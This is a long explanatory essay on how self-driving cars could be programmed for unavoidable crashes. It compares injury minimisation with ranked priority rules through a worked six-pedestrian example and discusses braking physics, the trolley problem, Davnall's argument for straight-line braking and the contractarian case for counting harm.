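# Injury minimisation versus rule-based priority in self-driving car crash programming

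## Two ways to program an emergency manoeuvre

A self-driving car is about to hit six people in its lane and cannot stop in time. It can avoid them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will hit one bystander.

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first philosophical papers on such cases to 2014, a few years after lawyers began writing about them. Many of the proposed answers are of two kinds. *Injury minimisation* means choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected injury, whoever bears it. *Rule-based priority* means following ranked rules about where the car may go or whom it must spare, however high the total expected injury. In the six-pedestrian case, injury minimisation sends the car onto the pavement, while most rule-based schemes keep it in the lane.

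Engineers have to decide how a car will respond to an emergency before one happens. Cars are heavy and fast and share the road with unpredictable people, so some crashes will happen however good the sensors are. Nyholm notes that handing control back to the person in the seat often doesn't help, because human reactions are too slow. In *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) point out that braking alone is also a policy, and somebody would have to defend it if the car hit a child when it could have swerved into a wall.

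### How a planner picks a path

The planner is the part of the driving software that turns sensor data into a path for the next few seconds. It starts from a prediction of where other road users will be. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that gives each nearby road user a most likely position at every future time step, with a spread of uncertainty around it. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes one that works from several sampled futures, each with its own probability, such as a cyclist riding straight on or turning left.

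Then the planner generates candidate paths. *RACP* (2024) describes a common method that combines a few speed choices (hold it, accelerate, yield) with a few sideways movements (keep the lane, change lane, nudge over). The number of candidates can be large. In *Waypoints Matter*, Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026) allowed their planner up to 4,000 curves per request, aimed at target points along the next 60 metres of road. With evenly spaced target points, an average of between 400 and 711 of those curves were usable, depending on the spacing.

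In its last steps, the planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) discards any path on which the car is predicted to overlap with an obstacle at the same moment. It then ranks the remaining paths by a weighted sum of terms such as jerkiness, travel time and an obstacle term, with fixed weights. The car sets off along the path with the lowest total, and the whole cycle repeats many times a second as new sensor data come in.

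This cycle can contain a crash policy even though nothing in it specifies whom to hit. In the six-pedestrian case, a filter that discards every path with a collision leaves no path, so the car follows whatever fallback the engineers wrote, which might be full braking in the lane. In a planner like the one Barbera and colleagues tested, the target points all lie on the centreline of the car's own route. No candidate path ends on the pavement, so the car stays on the road without anyone having weighed the bystander against the six.

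Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, also argues that the ethics of such software lies in the objective engineers write for scoring the car's options. A self-driving car makes a long sequence of small choices under uncertainty, each time taking the option with the best expected score, and never faces a single large choice with known results. Roff takes this as a reason to stop talking about dilemmas, but it seems at least as good a reason to ask what the objective should be when every option scores badly.

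### Injury minimisation

Injury minimisation answers that with a single number. For each path *a*, the planner computes the expected harm *H*:

*H(a) = p₁(a)·s₁(a) + p₂(a)·s₂(a) + … + pₙ(a)·sₙ(a)*

Here *p₁(a)* is the probability that person 1 suffers a collision if the car takes path *a*, and *s₁(a)* is how severe the injury would be, on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead). The sum runs over everyone within reach, including passengers. The car takes the path with the smallest *H*.

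Collision probability and severity are standard measures in engineering. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as expected collision severity. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a driving program with a penalty that combines the probability of a collision with the harm it would do.

Suppose that each person in the car's path has a 0.9 probability of being hit and that the injury would have severity 0.5. Each person then adds 0.45 to the total expected injury. The total is 6 × 0.45 = 2.7 for staying in the lane and 0.45 for swerving, so the car swerves. If the car had a little more braking distance, so that each of the six had only a 0.1 probability of being hit, the total for staying would fall to 0.3. This is less than the 0.45 for swerving, so the same formula would keep the car in its lane. Injury minimisation does not inherently favour swerving, and its result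 depends heavily on the estimates.

Injury minimisation also depends on whose harm the car counts. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenarios and compared a car that counted only its own risk with one that counted everyone's. The second car took on 7 to 9 percent more risk and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8 to 22 percent. The scenarios were ordinary merges and turns, and the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the percentages may not hold on real roads. The simulations do show that leaving people out of the total shifts risk onto them.

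### Ranked rules

A planner also evaluates rules numerically. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines a rule as a function that gives each outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A scheme counts as rule-based here because of how it combines these scores.

The usual way to compare paths under ranked rules is a *lexicographic order*, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. Each path has a list of scores, with the most important rule first. Of two paths, the one with the lower score at the first place where their lists differ wins. A lower-priority rule therefore matters only between paths that tie on every higher one.

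Take three rules, in this order:

1. Keep off the pavement.
2. Keep expected harm as low as possible.
3. Avoid hard braking.

In the six-pedestrian case, braking hard in the lane might score (0, 2.7, 1), braking gently in the lane (0, 4.2, 0), and swerving (1, 0.45, 1). The first rule eliminates the swerve. The second picks hard braking over gentle braking, so the third is not needed. Under this ranking, expected harm affects the choice only among paths that keep off the pavement.

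Most uses of the method are far less grim. Halder and colleagues illustrate it with a car that has to get past a broken-down vehicle. The method puts the path that collides in last place, however well it does otherwise. Among the other paths, it ranks one that returns to the car's lane above one that makes good progress but never returns.

A strict ranking is awkward when the scores are probabilities, because two paths almost never tie exactly. If the first rule were "minimise the chance of touching the kerb", the car would choose a path with a one-in-a-million advantage on that rule, no matter how many people that path endangered. Wongpiromsarn deals with this by setting a threshold for each rule and counting only the risk above it. All paths below the threshold then tie, and the car uses the next rule to choose between them.

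### The weighted sum

Many planners use a *weighted sum*, a single score that trades several aims against each other at fixed rates, so they are not a pure form of either family. Halder and colleagues call weighting the most common way to set priorities in motion planning.

If the score is expected harm plus a penalty of 1 for entering the pavement, swerving now scores 0.45 + 1 = 1.45. The table compares the three methods, again using an expected harm of 0.45 for each person in the car's path.

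| People in the lane | Expected harm if the car stays | Injury minimisation | Weighted sum | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | swerve | stay | stay |
| 6 | 2.70 | swerve | swerve | stay |

The weighted sum keeps the car off the pavement only until there are enough people in the lane. With this penalty the threshold is four people, and with a penalty of 10 it is twenty-four. The ranked rule keeps the car off the pavement however many people are in the lane, which no fixed penalty can do. More generally, Halder and colleagues state that weights that reproduce a lexicographic order exist only under special assumptions. They also complain that good weights vary from one traffic scene to another and take a lot of tuning. In a crash, choosing the weights is also a moral decision, since somebody has to pick how many people must be in the lane before the car drives onto the pavement.

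### Which rules?

"Rule-based" is a loose label. People who agree that totals should not decide may still disagree about what should.

One possible rule is to stay in the lane and brake. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that this should be the default because a car that leaves the road meets unfamiliar surfaces, is harder to control and may roll over, and because current systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral student. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, comes close to such a rule. As Hölzer summarises it, the car may swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, causes no collision with anyone in its new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably. The collision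 condition alone would rule out the swerve in the six-pedestrian case.

Another rule is to spare uninvolved people, meaning those who would be unharmed if the car kept its course, though writers differ on who counts as uninvolved. The software could also rank road users. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that does this and reduces the risk to each in order of priority. A ranking could put the most vulnerable first, with pedestrians ahead of motorcyclists and motorcyclists ahead of people in cars. Or the software could follow right of way and protect whoever is obeying the traffic rules.

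These rules agree in many scenes, but not all. Suppose a motorcyclist runs a red light into the car's path, and the car can avoid the motorcycle only by crossing into the next lane and striking a stationary car. Ranking by vulnerability favours the swerve, because the people in the stationary car are better protected than the motorcyclist. Staying in lane, sparing the uninvolved and following right of way all count against it. In another scene, the car is heading towards a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light, and could swerve towards a cyclist riding illegally against the traffic beside the crossing. Right of way favours the swerve, but the lane rule forbids it. Sparing the uninvolved also counts against it, because the cyclist, despite breaking the law, would be unharmed if the car went straight on.

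### The trolley problem and its limits

Discussions of crash programming often start from the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In Foot's case, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it run into five people or steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and compared this with a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both cases trade one life for five, yet in a study that Hölzer cites, about 90 percent of people found it permissible to flip the switch and only about 10 percent found it acceptable to push the man. The trolley problem is to find a good explanation for this difference, if there is one.

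Foot proposed that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. The trolley driver will kill somebody either way, so he may choose the path that kills fewer people. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on this view he should leave the switch alone. Thomson at first thought this plainly wrong, but accepted it in 2008. The self-driving car looks more like Foot's driver, since it will kill someone on either path, and this strengthens the case for minimising the number of people harmed. Someone defending a rule that protects people on the pavement can reply that, unlike the pavement, the trolley's side track was never a place where people could expect to be safe from vehicles.

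How far any of this applies to traffic is disputed. In 2016, Nyholm and the philosopher Jilles Smids gave three reasons for caution: trolley cases include only a handful of considerations, set aside moral and legal responsibility, and assume that everyone knows for certain what each option will lead to. Programmers can't make these simplifications. A car that swerves may miss the bystander or roll over, or the six may jump clear. Trolley cases give no guidance on how to compare a large chance of a broken leg with a small chance of a death, which a car that minimises expected harm must do for every path.

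Unlike the bystander at the switch in the trolley problem, who makes one choice, the programmer writes a policy. The same code will run in every car of the fleet, in situations that nobody listed beforehand. Its designers have months to think about it, so they can't excuse their decisions by saying they had only a split second to make them.

Some critics go further and deny that the dilemmas will occur. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that braking hard in a straight line is always the best option for a car in working order. If that is right, the two families lead to the same manoeuvre in practice, because staying in lane also minimises expected harm. Geoff Keeling replies that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and that they clarify what we care about even if no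 real crash fits them. This reply seems enough to justify studying the six-pedestrian case, but it does not show that the case is common.

The last difference concerns responsibility, including that of the people in the road. Nyholm describes a student who asks whether the person who pushes the man off the footbridge would go to jail, and a teacher who tells the student to set that question aside. After a real crash, responsibility is one of the first things people ask about. When one of Google's cars drove into a bus in 2016, the company accepted partial responsibility, while Tesla denied any after a car on autopilot hit a truck that same year and its occupant died. Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen observe that the people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, whereas someone in traffic may have created the danger through their own recklessness. Such a person may be *liable to harm*,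 meaning that they have lost the right not to bear a particular harm through a responsible choice of their own, even if they don't deserve it. The expected harm comes to 2.7 whether the six pedestrians ran out against a red light or are crossing on green, so it doesn't reflect any difference in liability.

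## Six pedestrians in the road and one bystander on the pavement

The six-pedestrian case has so far used one invented figure, an expected harm of 0.45 for anyone in the car's path. In a real emergency, the harm depends on how fast the car is going when it hits someone, and a car that swerves slows down less than one that brakes in a straight line. The case therefore needs speeds, distances and a separate risk for each path.

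An empty car is travelling at 50 km/h along a straight street when six people step into its lane, 10 metres ahead. A bystander stands on the pavement at about the same distance. Oncoming traffic fills the other lane. The car can brake as hard as possible in its lane and hit the six, or brake while steering onto the pavement and hit the bystander.

Similar cases are common in the literature. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) illustrates a choice between killing several pedestrians and killing one passer-by. Its scenarios make it certain who will die, so they need no braking distances or injury risks. The numbers below are stipulations added to such a case.

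### Speeds and risks

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.89 metres a second, so it travels 2.78 m in the 0.2 seconds before its brakes start to work. That leaves 7.22 m. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², its speed *v* when it reaches the six follows from

*v² = 13.89² − 2 × 8 × 7.22 ≈ 77*

which gives 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. To stop in time, the car would have needed 14.8 m.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six then has a 0.2 probability of serious injury and the bystander has a 0.4 probability. The bystander's is higher because tyres can brake less while steering, so the car reaches the bystander at a higher speed.

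Both figures are close to what happens in real crashes. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted risk curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle set to the sample's averages, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at *v* km/h is

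*p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (v − 42.8)))*

This comes to 0.19 at 32 km/h and 0.39 at 43 km/h, the speed at which the car would hit the bystander if steering left it only about 3.5 m/s² of braking. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the same study by IIHS, the American road-safety institute behind it, reports a 30 percent risk of serious injury at 43 km/h with a car of median height and a 62 percent risk with a median pickup truck.

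For simplicity, a serious or fatal injury counts as 1 and anything milder as 0, so expected harm is the expected number of people seriously injured or killed. Braking in the lane gives 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and swerving gives 0.4, so a car programmed to minimise injury swerves onto the pavement. With *n* people in the lane, braking gives 0.2*n*, so the car stays in the lane for one person and swerves for three or more. With two people, both options give 0.4.

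The break-even point depends on which injuries the software counts. Monfort and Mueller's curve for fatal injuries gives a probability of about 0.01 at 32 km/h and 0.04 at 43 km/h. If the software counted only deaths, the expected number would be about 0.06 for braking and 0.04 for swerving, and the break-even point would rise from two people to about four. The risk of death rises much faster with speed than the risk of serious injury, so counting only deaths weighs more heavily against the faster impact.

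If better braking cut the risk to 0.05 for each of the six, the total for staying in the lane would be 0.3, less than the bystander's 0.4, so the car would stay. On the curve, a risk of 0.05 corresponds to an impact at about 15 km/h. To slow to that speed within 10 m, the car would have to start braking within 0.08 seconds and brake at 9.8 m/s², roughly the limit on dry asphalt. With its original brakes, it would need almost 14 m.

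### What the priority rules require

"Stay in lane" simply means braking.

"Spare the uninvolved, then count" also keeps the car in its lane. The bystander would be unharmed if the car kept its course, so the first rule eliminates the swerve before the software counts anyone. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) offers a reason for putting the bystander first: people on the pavement take no active part in traffic and generally expect to be safe there, while people who step into the street implicitly consent to some risk of injury.

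The vulnerability ranking "pedestrians before vehicles" gives no answer here, because all seven people are on foot and nobody is in the car. The outcome depends on the tie-break, so a scheme that looks rule-based can still decide this case by counting people. If the tie-break is a head count, the car swerves even when the six face a risk of only 0.05 each and swerving increases the total expected harm. A tie-break on expected harm would give the same answers as injury minimisation.

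| Rule | Each of the six at 0.2 | Each of the six at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury minimisation | swerve (1.2 against 0.4) | stay (0.3 against 0.4) |
| Stay in lane | stay | stay |
| Spare the uninvolved, then count | stay | stay |
| Pedestrians before vehicles, no tie-break | no answer | no answer |
| Pedestrians before vehicles, then count heads | swerve | swerve |

With the risk at 0.2, a weighted sum swerves as long as its penalty for entering the pavement is below 0.8.

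### Changing the facts

In the next table, one fact changes at a time and the rest of the case stays the same. Each of the six pedestrians faces a risk of 0.2 unless the change affects that risk.

| What changes | Injury minimisation | Stay in lane | Spare the uninvolved, then count | Pedestrians before vehicles, then count heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six are crossing on a green signal | swerve | stay | depends on who is uninvolved | swerve |
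| A passenger is at risk instead of the bystander | swerve | stay | probably stay | swerve |
| The brakes have failed | swerve | stay | stay | swerve |
| The pavement is empty | swerve | stay | swerve | swerve |

If the six pedestrians are crossing on a green signal, the speeds and risks are the same as before, so injury minimisation still leads to a swerve. The result of the rule about uninvolved people now depends on how it defines "uninvolved". If it protects anyone who would be unharmed if the car kept its course, it still protects only the bystander. If it protects anyone who is where they may fairly expect to be safe from cars, it covers all seven people, including those crossing on green. Both options then break this first rule, so the software compares the number of people at risk and the car swerves. Rules can also distinguish collisions by fault. In a simulation in *Liability, Ethics,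 and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), this was enough to make the car stay in its lane instead of swerving. It helps less here, because a car that drives at 50 km/h towards people crossing on green is probably at fault whoever it hits.

In another version of the case, which Bonnefon and colleagues also illustrate, a concrete wall replaces the bystander and the car carries one passenger. Under injury minimisation, the car would stay in its lane only if the passenger's risk of serious injury from hitting the wall were above 1.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the car drives into the wall even if that is certain to injure the passenger seriously. With two passengers, it stays in its lane if each faces a risk above 0.6.

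"Pedestrians before vehicles" now gives a drastic answer, since the car must hit the wall to spare even one pedestrian, however many passengers it is carrying. The rule of sparing the uninvolved probably protects the passenger, who would be almost unharmed if the car kept its course, but people who travel by car are arguably involved in the danger it creates.

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) analyses a version in which an empty car has up to four pedestrians on one path and a rigid barrier on the other, at initial speeds of 12, 16 and 20 m/s. An algorithm that minimised severity always chose the barrier, since nobody was on board to be hurt. An algorithm that stayed on course also chose the barrier, but only because it was straight ahead. If the pedestrians had been straight ahead, this algorithm would have hit them even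 though the car was empty.

If the brakes fail, the car hits whoever is in its path at 50 km/h, where Monfort and Mueller's curve gives a risk of about 0.55. The summed risk is 3.3 for staying in the lane and 0.55 for swerving. Because steering no longer reduces braking, injury minimisation favours swerving whenever at least two people are in the lane. This variant is the closest to a runaway trolley, and the one in which the lane rule adds the most injury risk compared with swerving.

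If the pavement is empty, a successful swerve injures no one. A strict lane rule still keeps the car in the lane, which results in 1.2 expected serious injuries and benefits nobody. That is hard to defend, and most people who favour the rule would probably amend it to "keep off the pavement unless it is clear". The amended rule needs a standard for "clear", because the car's sensors can show only that somebody is unlikely to be there. One option is a threshold like Wongpiromsarn's, below which the software treats the risk as zero. Injury minimisation needs no such threshold here, because it accepts the swerve even when somebody is certainly on the pavement.

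### When steering beats braking

Engineers who design collision-avoidance systems mostly work on the last of these variants, in which the car may have clear space to steer into. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes four algorithms that model a prototype for protecting cyclists and pedestrians. Three of them only brake. The fourth steers if braking can't prevent the collision, and if steering can't either, it brakes to reduce the impact speed as much as possible. In the six-pedestrian case, where steering also ends in a collision, a car using this logic would brake in its lane without comparing one person with six.

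Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, give formulas for the latest moment at which each manoeuvre still works. The answer is a number of seconds before impact, measured at the car's current speed *v*:

*T(brake) = v / (2 × a₁)*

*T(swerve) = √(2y / a₂) + 0.1*

Here *a₁* is the braking deceleration, *a₂* the sideways acceleration and *y* how far sideways the car has to move. The 0.1 seconds allows time for the steering to respond. The time needed to brake grows with speed but the time needed to swerve doesn't, so braking distance grows with the square of speed and swerving distance only in proportion to speed. For a full lane change of 3.6 m on a dry road, Ackermann and colleagues calculate that the two distances are equal at about 72 km/h. Below that speed, the car can wait longer if it brakes, and above it, the car can wait longer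 if it swerves. Their system swerves only if the neighbouring lane has room, and brakes otherwise.

De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, likewise find that cars able to swerve as well as brake can follow each other more closely at high speeds. They assume comfortable braking and a free lane or shoulder, and both assumptions favour swerving.

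A pedestrian takes up less room than a car, so the speed above which steering needs less distance than braking is lower. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car avoiding a pedestrian near one edge of its path. At 50 km/h, the car had to start braking at least 13.2 m away or steering at least 11.3 m away. When the pedestrian was running and would have been hit by the middle of the car's front, steering could not prevent the collision at any speed, but full braking could at up to 40 km/h.

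The swerve in the six-pedestrian case works as described only if the six are bunched together on the side of the lane away from the pavement. At 10 m, even the car in these simulations could neither stop nor steer clear of one pedestrian. With the delay and grip assumed earlier, Ackermann and colleagues' formula gives a sideways movement of only 0.8 to 1.1 m by the time the car reaches the six, depending on whether the 0.2-second delay already includes the steering response. A car 1.8 m wide has to move more than a metre to miss even one person standing in the middle of its path.

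If the six pedestrians are spread across the lane, the swerving car hits some of them as well as the bystander. Suppose it hits two of the six and then the bystander, all at about 43 km/h. Each of the three then has a risk of 0.4, which gives a total of 1.2, the same as for braking.

### Davnall's argument for braking in a straight line

The argument for straight-line braking that Nyholm reports comes from Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), which bases it on doubts of this kind. The argument concerns a properly serviced car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, when neither potential obstacle is another vehicle on the road.

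The argument starts from the fact that a rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, and can take only a limited force before it starts to slide. Davnall compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering both draw on. A car that steers hard must therefore either brake less, and so hit anything in its path at a higher speed, or exceed the limit and skid.

Davnall describes the braking and steering forces as adding up, which overstates how much steering reduces braking. The forces act at right angles, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. A car with 8 m/s² of grip that brakes at 3.5 m/s² has about 7.2 m/s² left for steering, rather than the 4.5 m/s² that Davnall's description implies. The trade-off is still severe, since this car is braking at less than half of its maximum.

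A skidding car is also harder for other people to predict, and it may spin and hit something with its side or rear instead of its front. Car fronts have crumple zones that protect the occupants and sloping bonnets that are meant to reduce harm to pedestrians. Davnall cites a British study by D. C. Richards in which a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph (48 km/h) was 3 percent in a frontal collision and 25 percent in an impact to the driver's side.

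That difference could decide the passenger variant if the software counted only deaths. Braking into the six pedestrians carries about 0.06 expected deaths. Hitting the wall head-on would carry about 0.03, so the car should swerve, but the figure could be 0.25 if the car slid into the wall sideways. The software would therefore have to predict how the car would hit the wall before choosing whether to swerve.

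The second part of the argument concerns risk. Davnall thinks the question of which outcome is worse can't be separated from the engineering question of how likely each one is, and borrows an example from Barbara Fried about a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Large building projects carry a small risk of killing someone, but the city is deciding how much to spend on safety, not choosing between a worker's life and an afternoon of sport. Davnall argues that the car likewise chooses between a controlled manoeuvre that gives the lowest impact speed and an uncontrolled one that could end in many ways, rather than between hitting one person and hitting another.

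A swerve would then be justified only if the outcomes differed greatly and the car could tell that they did. It can't detect many of the differences that philosophers have put into their cases. Sensors won't show that a pedestrian is drunk, and looking up people's records during the emergency would take too long, so the car would have to constantly collect personal data about everyone nearby. Davnall regards a difference in numbers as the most plausible source of a real dilemma, but argues that the car could misjudge the numbers too. The car views a crowd from the side and may miss people standing behind others. Children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of the swerve. Somebody may step out of a shop or from behind a parked van.

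Braking also has practical advantages. Other road users expect it, and the law often supports it. Davnall notes that the British Highway Code's rule for emergencies begins "Brake immediately". And since the software sets a policy for a whole fleet, an occasional swerve that would turn out well doesn't justify swerving if the software can't distinguish it from those that would turn out badly.

### How far the argument removes the conflict

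The numbers of the six-pedestrian case offer a test of whether injury minimisation really does agree with "stay in lane".

A small miscount alone doesn't change the result that expected harm is greater in the lane. Hidden people in the lane would strengthen the case for swerving. Any on the pavement would weaken it, but the totals would be equal only if three people were there, at 0.4 each.

Loss of control matters more. Suppose that a failed swerve hits all seven people at a risk of 0.4 each, for a total of 2.8, and that this happens with probability *q*. Swerving is then worse than braking if

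*0.4 × (1 − q) + 2.8 × q > 1.2*

which is true when *q* is above one third. Davnall gives no probability for losing control, and a third seems high for a modern car on a dry street. It seems less far-fetched on a wet one, or for a car that hits a kerb at an angle.

The strongest support for Davnall comes from the distances in Esquer and colleagues' simulations. At 50 km/h, the last point at which the car can steer round one pedestrian is 11.3 m away. This comparison generously assumes that it could steer round all six from there. If it brakes fully instead, it hits them at about 22 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's curve gives a risk of 0.09 at that speed, or 0.54 summed over the six. If the car steers without slowing down and hits the bystander at 50 km/h, the risk is 0.55, so swerving has no advantage even with six people against one.

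So at ordinary city speeds, when a car with good brakes is too close to stop but far enough away to steer clear, braking will usually do little worse than swerving, and often better. The gap of 1.2 to 0.4 in the original case came from assuming weaker brakes, a slower reaction and a swerve that misses all six from only 10 m away. This supports Davnall's argument at speeds of around 50 km/h, but does not establish it as a general law.

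At 80 km/h the result is very different. Esquer and colleagues found that the time needed to steer round an obstacle levels off as speed increases. About 0.8 seconds, or 18 m, should therefore still be enough to steer round one pedestrian, while stopping takes about 30 m even with their strong brakes. A car that starts to brake 18 m away hits the six at almost 60 km/h, with a risk of about 0.7 each, or 4.2 in total. The bystander's risk can't be more than 1. Braking would carry less total risk only if a swerving car were more likely than not to lose control and injure all seven.

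Davnall expects any swerve at such speeds to be "absurdly risky", because a faster car takes more force to deflect. But Esquer and colleagues simulated emergency lane changes at up to 120 km/h, with limits on steering and sideways acceleration to keep the car controllable. Their results count against the claim that swerving around something within stopping distance is always wildly dangerous, though the simulated car had open space beside it, so they don't show that a real car could safely mount a kerb at 80 km/h. Busy pavements are rare beside roads with traffic that fast, and a cyclist on the shoulder of a country road is a more likely victim.

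Some of the variants fall outside the argument. It assumes working brakes, because brake failures are rare and a self-driving car would monitor its brakes and require timely servicing. This makes the variant with failed brakes unlikely but doesn't settle what the car should do in it. The argument also doesn't cover the variant with an empty pavement, where the swerve needn't end in a collision. Davnall would still urge caution there, since a car can skid on a verge, roll into a ditch or encounter someone it hadn't detected.

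A larger gap is that the solution covers only one moving vehicle, as Davnall says. Davnall concedes that if a heavy truck veers into the car's lane, it may be safer to mount the kerb and brake there. Braking does little to reduce the force of a collision with a vehicle that keeps coming. Geoff Keeling's defence of trolley cases relies on examples like this. In one, from *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and braking leads to a collision. A vehicle behind the car causes a similar problem. In Davnall's own example, a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind it. It would be best to brake less sharply and hit the tarpaulin, but the car might not be able to tell a harmless object from one that it must not hit. For such cases, Davnall claims only that always making an emergency stop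 is good enough to be worth considering.

Even where Davnall's argument succeeds, it supports the lane rule for a reason that many of the rule's defenders don't share. Davnall favours braking because it is the least risky policy overall, so the argument protects the bystander only while that remains true. If better sensors and steering made a safe and accurate swerve possible, the same reasoning would justify swerving onto the pavement. People who think it wrong to hit a bystander to save six others would object most strongly to a car with that ability, because it would be the most likely to do so.

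## The contract argument for counting and the survival lottery

Davnall's argument leaves some cases in which a swerve would lower the total expected injury. A defender of injury minimisation could say that less injury is better, but that won't persuade anyone who thinks the bystander has a right to be left alone. A more ambitious, *contractarian* argument, published by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller in 2017, tries to justify the rule by showing that rational people would all agree to it for their own benefit. Hübner and White (2018) explain this argument at length in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* before attacking it.

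### Why owners shouldn't choose their own settings

Gogoll and Müller begin by considering whether to let each owner decide how the car behaves in a crash. This has some appeal in a society where people disagree about ethics. In their simplified model, owners choose between a setting that protects the car's occupants above all and one that minimises harm to everyone.

In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 if both cars protect their occupants and 1 if both minimise harm. These figures follow if two people share one car, the third is alone in the other, and only one car's occupants can survive. Cars that minimise harm always sacrifice the person travelling alone, while cars that protect their occupants work against each other, leaving it to chance whether one person dies or two.

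Johanna, the owner in the example, is equally likely to be any of the three people. Her risk of death is therefore 1/2 if both cars are selfish and 1/3 if both minimise harm. The table also includes the mixed cases, assuming that chance decides the outcome when the two settings conflict.

| Johanna's risk of death | Other car minimises harm | Other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
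| Her car protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the other car does. The other owner reasons the same way, so both end up with a risk of 1/2 when they could have had 1/3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Many generous owners might accept dying to save a larger group, but only if others would do the same for them. Among selfish cars their risk is 2/3, so over time they switch too. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should make one setting mandatory.

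This is a good argument for a common rule between cars, but it doesn't extend to pedestrians, who have no setting to choose. A person who went everywhere by car would be safest if all cars minimised harm to each other's occupants and ignored harm to pedestrians. The argument needs a second step to cover the six-pedestrian case, where nobody is in the car.

### Seven equally likely positions

People don't know which position they will occupy in a future crash. Gogoll and Müller infer from this that a rational person should treat every position as equally likely. An article in ERCIM News makes this easier to accept by noting that the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning, a cyclist during the day and a passenger in the evening.

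The six-pedestrian case has seven positions. Someone with a 1/7 chance of being in each of them faces these risks of serious injury:

*Braking: (6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) / 7 ≈ 0.171*

*Swerving: (6 × 0 + 1 × 0.4) / 7 ≈ 0.057*

A car that swerves cuts this person's risk by two thirds. The risk is always the total expected harm divided by seven, so whatever the harm figures, the manoeuvre with the lowest total is also the safest for anyone equally likely to be in any position. People in that situation who care only about themselves should want injury minimisation.

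The economist John Harsanyi used the same reasoning in 1953 about how a society should distribute goods. A person who has a probability of 1/N of becoming each of a society's N members has the expected utility

*EU = (1/N)·U₁ + (1/N)·U₂ + … + (1/N)·U_N = (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N) / N*

where *U₁* measures how well the first member's life goes, and so on. The right-hand side is the society's average utility, so a self-interested chooser picks the society with the highest average. Gogoll and Müller put injuries in the place of goods.

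Hübner and White notice that Harsanyi treats ignorance of one's position as a moral requirement on anyone who wants to choose fairly, while Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about traffic. Their assumption is doubtful. Let *b* be the probability that a person who ends up in the six-pedestrian case is the bystander. Braking then gives this person a risk of 0.2 × (1 − *b*) and swerving a risk of 0.4 × *b*, so braking is safer if *b* is above one third. If all seven positions are equally likely, *b* is only one seventh. But someone who walks a lot and looks carefully before crossing could easily have a *b* above one third, and would then have a selfish reason to vote for cars that stay in their lane.

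Defenders can fall back on Harsanyi's version, in which a fair chooser ignores such advantages. That seems reasonable, but the argument then no longer rests on self-interest alone. Critics can also ask why a fair chooser should ignore a person's own habits in traffic.

The argument also depends on a particular attitude to risk. Gogoll and Müller's chooser considers only the average over the seven positions. A more cautious chooser might want the worst position to be as good as possible, and would then prefer braking, under which nobody faces a risk above 0.2. The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory Bracanović (2024) summarises in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, also had people choose without knowing their place in society. He expected them to accept inequalities only where these help the worst-off. Applied to crashes, such caution has the odd result that the car would still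 brake in its lane with sixty people ahead of it, because the risk to each would still be 0.2.

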